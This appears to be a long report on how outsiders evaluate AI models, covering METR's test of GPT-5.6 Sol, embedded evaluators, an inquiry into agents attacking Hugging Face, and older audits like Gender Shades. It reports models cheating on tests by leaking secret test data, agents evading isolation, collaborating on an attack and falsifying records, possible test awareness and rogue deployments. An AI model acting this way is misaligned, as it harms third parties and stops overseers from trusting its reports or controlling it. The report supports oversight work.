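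Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum under the EU code and that leading developers could provide AL2 now. They found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with full white-box access, but they relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements. They also accept that others could interpret the code differently.

Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see output probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, and one who works for several companies could pass ideas from one to another. Long tests take staff time and can delay a release. A developer may also change the model substantially during the 20 days, leaving the evaluator with results for an outdated version. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need.

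That rule is hard to apply because the developer usually decides what the assessor needs, and an assessor may not know which document to ask for. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of the security risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting accounts and logging what evaluators do. They also warn that one kind of access can't always replace another. For example, an evaluator with a thousand pages of internal reports and only a week to work will probably not read most of them.

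### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, 2026, shows how a test can go wrong even with fairly good access. OpenAI gave METR the final and railfree versions of Sol, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tool, and answers to a risk questionnaire. METR planned to measure the model's "time horizon" on software tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete about half the time. To estimate it, METR first times people doing the tasks and then runs the model on the same tasks, about eight times each in the original study. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.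 One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. To take an invented example, a model with a horizon of four hours and a b of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model can work alone, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model may finish much faster. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed knew less about each task than a professional would know about their everyday work. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and published a warning from one of the measure's main authors that many people overstate its precision.

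Sol cheated too often for the method to work. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

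The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Problem with the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol might have been able to solve some of these tasks honestly |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Sol did not show that it could solve these tasks |
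| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several of the most informative long tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the interval in the last row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work. The horizon depends on where success falls to 50%, so losing the results for a few long tasks can change it greatly. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it considered 270 hours far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

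METR notes that Sol's cheating rate can also depend on the wording of the tasks and the instructions in the test software. In AISI's hacking tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training that made Sol more persistent. Its summary of METR's report in the system card links to the full version but leaves out all three estimates.

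### METR's conclusions and OpenAI's review

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own measurement did little to support it, so METR had to rely on other evidence, much of it from OpenAI. The trend is also weaker evidence when the question is whether a new model has departed from it.

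METR was somewhat reassured because Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and because OpenAI had detected incidents in its internal use of the model and told METR about them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. It credited OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train the model against its reasoning traces, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

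Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed to a result from Apollo Research that makes this less reassuring. Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised tests less often, or recognised them without saying so. METR similarly wrote that it would become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

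OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential information and would not interfere with its conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone, or make any other changes it considered a problem. It could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still supported the arrangement as a way to try out outside testing methods without the extra friction of a formal relationship.

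In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. In a summary that month, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

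METR had already written in the Sol report that a traditional pre-release test could not establish whether models were simply getting better at evading a company's monitoring. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For a fuller picture of Mythos 5.2, METR referred readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That assessment drew on much more internal information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

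## What changes when outside evaluators work inside the company?

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work on a developer's premises and in its systems for a set period. They now have part of the internal access that METR called for in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why testing a finished model can come too late

Outside evaluators have usually received a model's final checkpoint shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise during this internal use. For example, a model with goals its developer did not intend might set up unsupervised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training.

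Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, which an evaluator who has only the model can't check. For example, the harm a badly behaved model can do depends partly on whether the company monitors every place the model runs, and on what staff do when they see something worrying.

Apollo's third reason is evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so evaluators would learn more from records of its ordinary work, which only the company has.

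Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. The incident supports this argument, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and so would not have given to pre-release testers. But embedded assessors might have missed the problems too. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outsider, and the attack still went on for several days.

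### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published the first broad attempt to assess risks inside several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used those models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, summarises the results.

METR wanted to know what the companies' internal AI agents could do, whether they would try to cause harm and whether they would succeed. It measured the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own systems. The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

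METR also collected incidents of misbehaviour from public reports, private disclosures by the companies and its own tests. It rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

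METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

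Some of the evidence came from the companies, and METR could not fully check it. METR thought monitoring the models' written reasoning would probably work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Training records would have been stronger evidence. Private disclosures also leave out incidents that a company has missed or decided not to mention.

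METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its release. It lists a second exercise that ran from August to October 2026.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack tested how much outsiders could learn after an incident. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research agreed on its scope with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and published their findings on August 26. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

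In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them tasks from a hacking benchmark whose designers estimate that 30–40% of tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way. Many agents therefore looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

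The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The investigators found only small trials, but could not rule out subtler falsifications.

The extra visits led the investigators to significantly expand and revise their report. At first they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 that it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If they had been limited to the original two days, they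 would have published a less reliable report.

OpenAI had agreed to only seven questions, one of which it had proposed. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The period they examined ended on July 13, although the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that. They could not run the research model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it redacted some context about how that model was trained and used. Readers can learn a lot from the report about what the agents did, but much less about why OpenAI failed to stop them.

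The investigators also had more evidence than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of model use that OpenAI provided free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

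### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In it, as Gyges quotes him, he asks every frontier company to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever its rivals did, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

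On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. Both companies signed the White House accord later that month, but its wording on outside evaluators does not mention employee-like access.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic described embedded evaluators as people who could watch a model develop during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. It also admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

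METR's employee-like access followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-member team workspace and company equipment. Anthropic was also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says it runs the programme so that evaluators can publish conclusions about safety information that it can't release itself.

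The new terms give METR more freedom. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions under the new arrangement.

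Anthropic can still withhold evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted parts of that assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing this unfavorable conclusion, but readers cannot check all of the reasoning behind it.

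### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, 2026, after reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table draws on statements by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and on Apollo's and Transluce's own announcements. In METR's row, reinforcement learning means training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

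| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Time and promised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to work covertly against OpenAI, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
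| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, in order to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public results as the work progresses |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI may have missed; a preliminary agreement also covers OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A first phase limited to one run; findings published after OpenAI's redactions |
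| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect faults such as deception | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December; a public report, then a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

Apollo's assessment fits the argument for embedding most closely, because it follows the same concern through training, testing and internal use. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the run OpenAI selected. Transluce may add some of its own tests to those it reviews.

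Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but the public will probably learn less from it than from the other three.

### The terms of the pilot

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report under similar conditions, and will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

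These terms are more open than those OpenAI described in November 2025. At the time, OpenAI required outside testers to get written approval before publishing, and its sample contract made even the agreement's terms confidential. Apollo Research calls the right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. Anthropic's terms with METR do not appear to include this restriction. It weakens the pilot where the case for embedding is strongest, because outsiders can't otherwise test internal models. If Transluce found serious deception in one of them, it could not report this publicly, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it from the full, unredacted findings.

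Apollo can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety check during a training run. Apollo could look for the gap in the training records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If the records didn't show it and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could publish that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning may never reach the public if no document supports it.

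If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which it can also approach directly. The committee is separate from the staff whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

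**Conflicts of interest.** Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI is covering computing costs and supplying equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This gives OpenAI a say in who assesses it, though some screening is reasonable for people who will handle a company's secrets. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

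### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce writes that its access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge, although it may satisfy the White House accord. He is still glad that OpenAI chose credible partners and useful questions without being forced to.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have something uncomfortable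 to report from contacting the team.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. An assessor can have deep access to the areas under examination, but an employee can also stumble on a problem in an area that nobody thought to examine.

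OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. NPR's account does not establish that the dismissals were connected to the evaluators.

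Gyges argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can send its supervisors home. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. An embedded assessment is especially hard to repeat because another group would need the same private records.

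The participants argue that these limits are worth accepting because even narrow access lets them see things they could not see before. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedding a good first step, but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo wants developers to make definite safety claims that evaluators can try to prove false. Its pilot partly follows this design, since one clear counterexample would refute the claim that "models have not attempted subversion during internal use."

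Wijk and colleagues argue that their investigation, though short, set a valuable precedent for bringing in outsiders early, while the company is still working out what happened. Transluce expects its pilot to lead to broader access in 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details. It says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and it plans to keep doing research that doesn't require private access.

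## What can outsiders find out without the developer's help?

Outsiders who test a model without the developer's agreement see only what a customer sees or what anyone can download. They can still find faults that the developer never measured or never mentioned, as long as they can reliably determine the right answers. Two older studies, one of face-analysis software and one of a hospital warning system, show how this works.

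### Gender Shades

In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which runs Face++, all let customers submit photographs over the internet. Finding suitable photographs was the hard part, because about 80% and 86% of the people in two widely used collections of test faces had lighter skin. A product could score well on those collections and still fail on darker-skinned people.

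Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person's sex and, with a dermatologist's help, rated their skin tone on a six-point scale. They compared the products' error rates for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women, and published the results as *Gender Shades* in 2018.

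Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added products from two more companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows error rates from both studies.

| Product | Everyone, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
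| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

Microsoft's product was wrong 6.3% of the time overall but wrong for one darker-skinned woman in five, which a customer who knew only the overall rate would not have guessed. All three companies named in the first study later released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that publicly naming a company made a difference. But five companies are a small sample, and the second test used the same photographs, so the improvement on other faces may have been smaller.

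IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and analysis software in 2020. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses a person's gender. By then, both companies were also under pressure over police surveillance and privacy, so these decisions cannot be credited to the two studies alone.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes the patient-record software in many American hospitals, supplied a model that repeatedly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

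Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and reported the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They did not need Epic's cooperation because the hospital, as a customer, had both the model's scores and the patients' records. The public lacks this access, but any large customer could have done the same check.

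The Michigan team used the "area under the curve" to measure how well Epic's sepsis model ranked patients. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. Epic had told its customers to expect between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Warnings are most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors have failed to treat promptly, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

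Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently, which could explain part of the gap between their results. But a hospital that relied on Epic's figures could not have known how much its own results would depend on the tuning or the definition.

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the medical news outlet STAT, the company changed the model's definition of sepsis and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, another Michigan team re-examined the original version and found that it did about as well as a coin toss when they counted only scores calculated before treatment began. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from data that reflected doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

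### Testing what anyone can buy

Outsiders now test language models in much the same way, but they usually test many at once. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes 3,000 questions, which the company keeps private. The model answers each question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search, and it may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

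The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

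A model with a rate of 50% can give wrong answers to far fewer than half of the questions, because the rate leaves out the questions it got right. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, or about 1,740, and gave wrong answers to roughly 140 of the other 1,260. The test's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Carbon would be safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who can might prefer Opus.

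With this many questions, chance could move the rates for Carbon and Opus by only two or three points, so the gap between them is real for questions of this kind. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

Artificial Analysis sometimes tests models with the developer's cooperation. When it published its results for Carbon, Google had released the model only to selected users, so Artificial Analysis had access that most of the public lacked. In November it also announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch a different benchmark. Readers should know both facts when Google's models rank first, though neither shows that the results are wrong.

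Outsiders can also use public tests to check a company's advertising. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promoted the model as its most intelligent. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article in the French technology publication LeMagIT, reported that neither Artificial Analysis nor Vals AI, another testing company, had found a major advance. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 on the company's general index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In programming, it scored two points higher than Sol and used a third as many tokens.

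These scores are as hard to compare over time as the developers' own. GPT-6 Astra's score on the general index had fallen to about 57 by November, but Artificial Analysis had released a new version of the index in the meantime, so the drop doesn't mean the model got worse.

### Testing models on real work

Epoch AI tested models on the work its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, argue that standard benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. They used tasks such as designing a graphic and planning a research project, and marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test covered six models and 11 tasks.

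The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, which does not mean they could do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader who checked only that the experiment ran and the report was complete might have missed the mistake.

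Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A customer who looked only at the index could easily overestimate how well those two would do this kind of work.

Epoch removes tasks from the test once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step. These removals keep the test difficult but make it more likely that no model will pass. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, so the results may not apply to other kinds of office work.

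The Remote Labor Index, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, covers a wider range of work. Human judges compare a model's output on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, with work that a client paid a professional to do. A project counts as a success only if the model's work is at least as good as the professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index launched. The newer models also had better supporting software, so improvements in the models account for only part of the increase. Nearly acceptable work gets no credit, which is one reason the index's scores are much lower than Epoch's.

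### What open weights allow

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over testing. Anyone with suitable computers can keep an exact copy and run the same test on it years later. They can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, study its internal activity, or train it further to remove its refusals. They don't need an account that the developer could suspend, and their test questions never pass through the developer's servers. Outsiders can do much less through a public interface. Some developers' programming interfaces have returned probabilities or allowed further training, but the developer sets the limits and can withdraw either.

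METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models and marks three of them "No company involvement". All three concern open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. In the largest, from June 2025, METR ran each of six models eight times on each of 131 tasks. It combined these results with results from a set of shorter tasks to estimate time horizons, the measure it later tried to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol.

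| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 minutes | 2 to 11 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 minutes | 9 to 35 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 27 minutes | 14 to 51 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 minutes | 11 to 42 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 minutes | 13 to 64 minutes |

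OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of working alone as the best late-2024 models. The wide intervals make finer comparisons unreliable. For instance, the table gives little evidence that DeepSeek's May update to R1 improved it.

The estimates also depended on METR's methods. In February, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) put the model's horizon at 30 minutes, using 83 tasks, and noted that this estimate was very sensitive to the software METR used to run the model as an agent. The June estimate for the same model was 18 minutes. The June interval includes 30 minutes, so the two results are compatible, but a reader who saw only one could be misled.

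METR spent about one working day on each model trying to bring out its abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so the true horizons may be longer. It also warned that its setup would not reliably catch a model deliberately underperforming. To look for cheating, METR used another AI model, then read the most suspicious transcripts and confirmed 38 attempts in the 6,288 runs. Most involved writing code tailored to the test cases or altering the tests, and none earned full marks.

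METR didn't use most of what open weights allow. It ran the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies hosting them, and did not report examining their internal activity. Open weights still gave it a choice of hosts and let it test a Qwen model a year after its release. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found that R1 cost between 5 and 28 times less to use than comparable models from seven months earlier, depending on the host.

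Later work suggests the gap between open and closed models has persisted. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model did about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A regulator can therefore use a closed model's test results as a rough warning of what models that anyone can download may soon be able to do.

### What outsiders cannot see

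Most of the strongest models have closed weights, so their developers can change them at any time. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. They could make the comparison because OpenAI offered both dated versions through its programming interface. People using the ChatGPT website could not choose between versions, and an outsider who tests a product like that may publish results for a version that is no longer available.

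Outsiders also have no access to models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. With a public model, they often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. Adan and colleagues point out that even an evaluator who fully controls a test's design cannot rigorously examine many safety properties through a black-box interface.

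Developers' terms of service forbid some tests. They commonly prohibit bypassing safeguards, extracting information about how a model works, or using its output to build a competing product. A red teamer has to break the rule against bypassing safeguards to find out whether they work. The usual penalty is losing the account. Reid Southen, a film artist, showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce stills from well-known films, and the company repeatedly banned him.

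Legal action is less common but more frightening. In 2024, OpenAI told an American court that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. It was referring to prompting ChatGPT until it repeated the newspaper's articles. OpenAI made the claim while the Times was suing it, rather than in an ordinary research dispute, but the claim might still worry a university's lawyers.

American law gives testers partial protection. In 2020, a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main anti-hacking law, in a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination with fake profiles. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but it is less clear that this covers tests for bias, and companies can still sue. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined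 to recommend an exemption for researchers who bypass a model's safeguards to study problems such as bias, partly because it thought account bans were the real obstacle.

Some tests are illegal whatever the tester's motives. Longpre and colleagues warn that someone who finds that an image model produces child sexual abuse material may break the law just by possessing the evidence or sending it to the developer.

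### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors, including Southen, proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI models in good faith. In the legal part, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting a dangerous fault before publishing it. In the technical part, the developer promises not to suspend their accounts for this work. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

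The proposal drew on computer security, where many companies already promise not to sue people who report weaknesses responsibly. Several AI developers had made similar promises by 2024, but these mainly covered traditional security flaws and often let the company decide who was acting in good faith. A researcher studying bias or copyright could not be sure of being covered.

Developers worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. A request for help with a biological weapon looks the same whoever sends it, so monitoring that catches attackers will also catch testers. Published jailbreaks can also help people who want to misuse the model. Tests can harm third parties too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on AI agents that tried to exploit Epoch's website during someone else's alignment evaluation.

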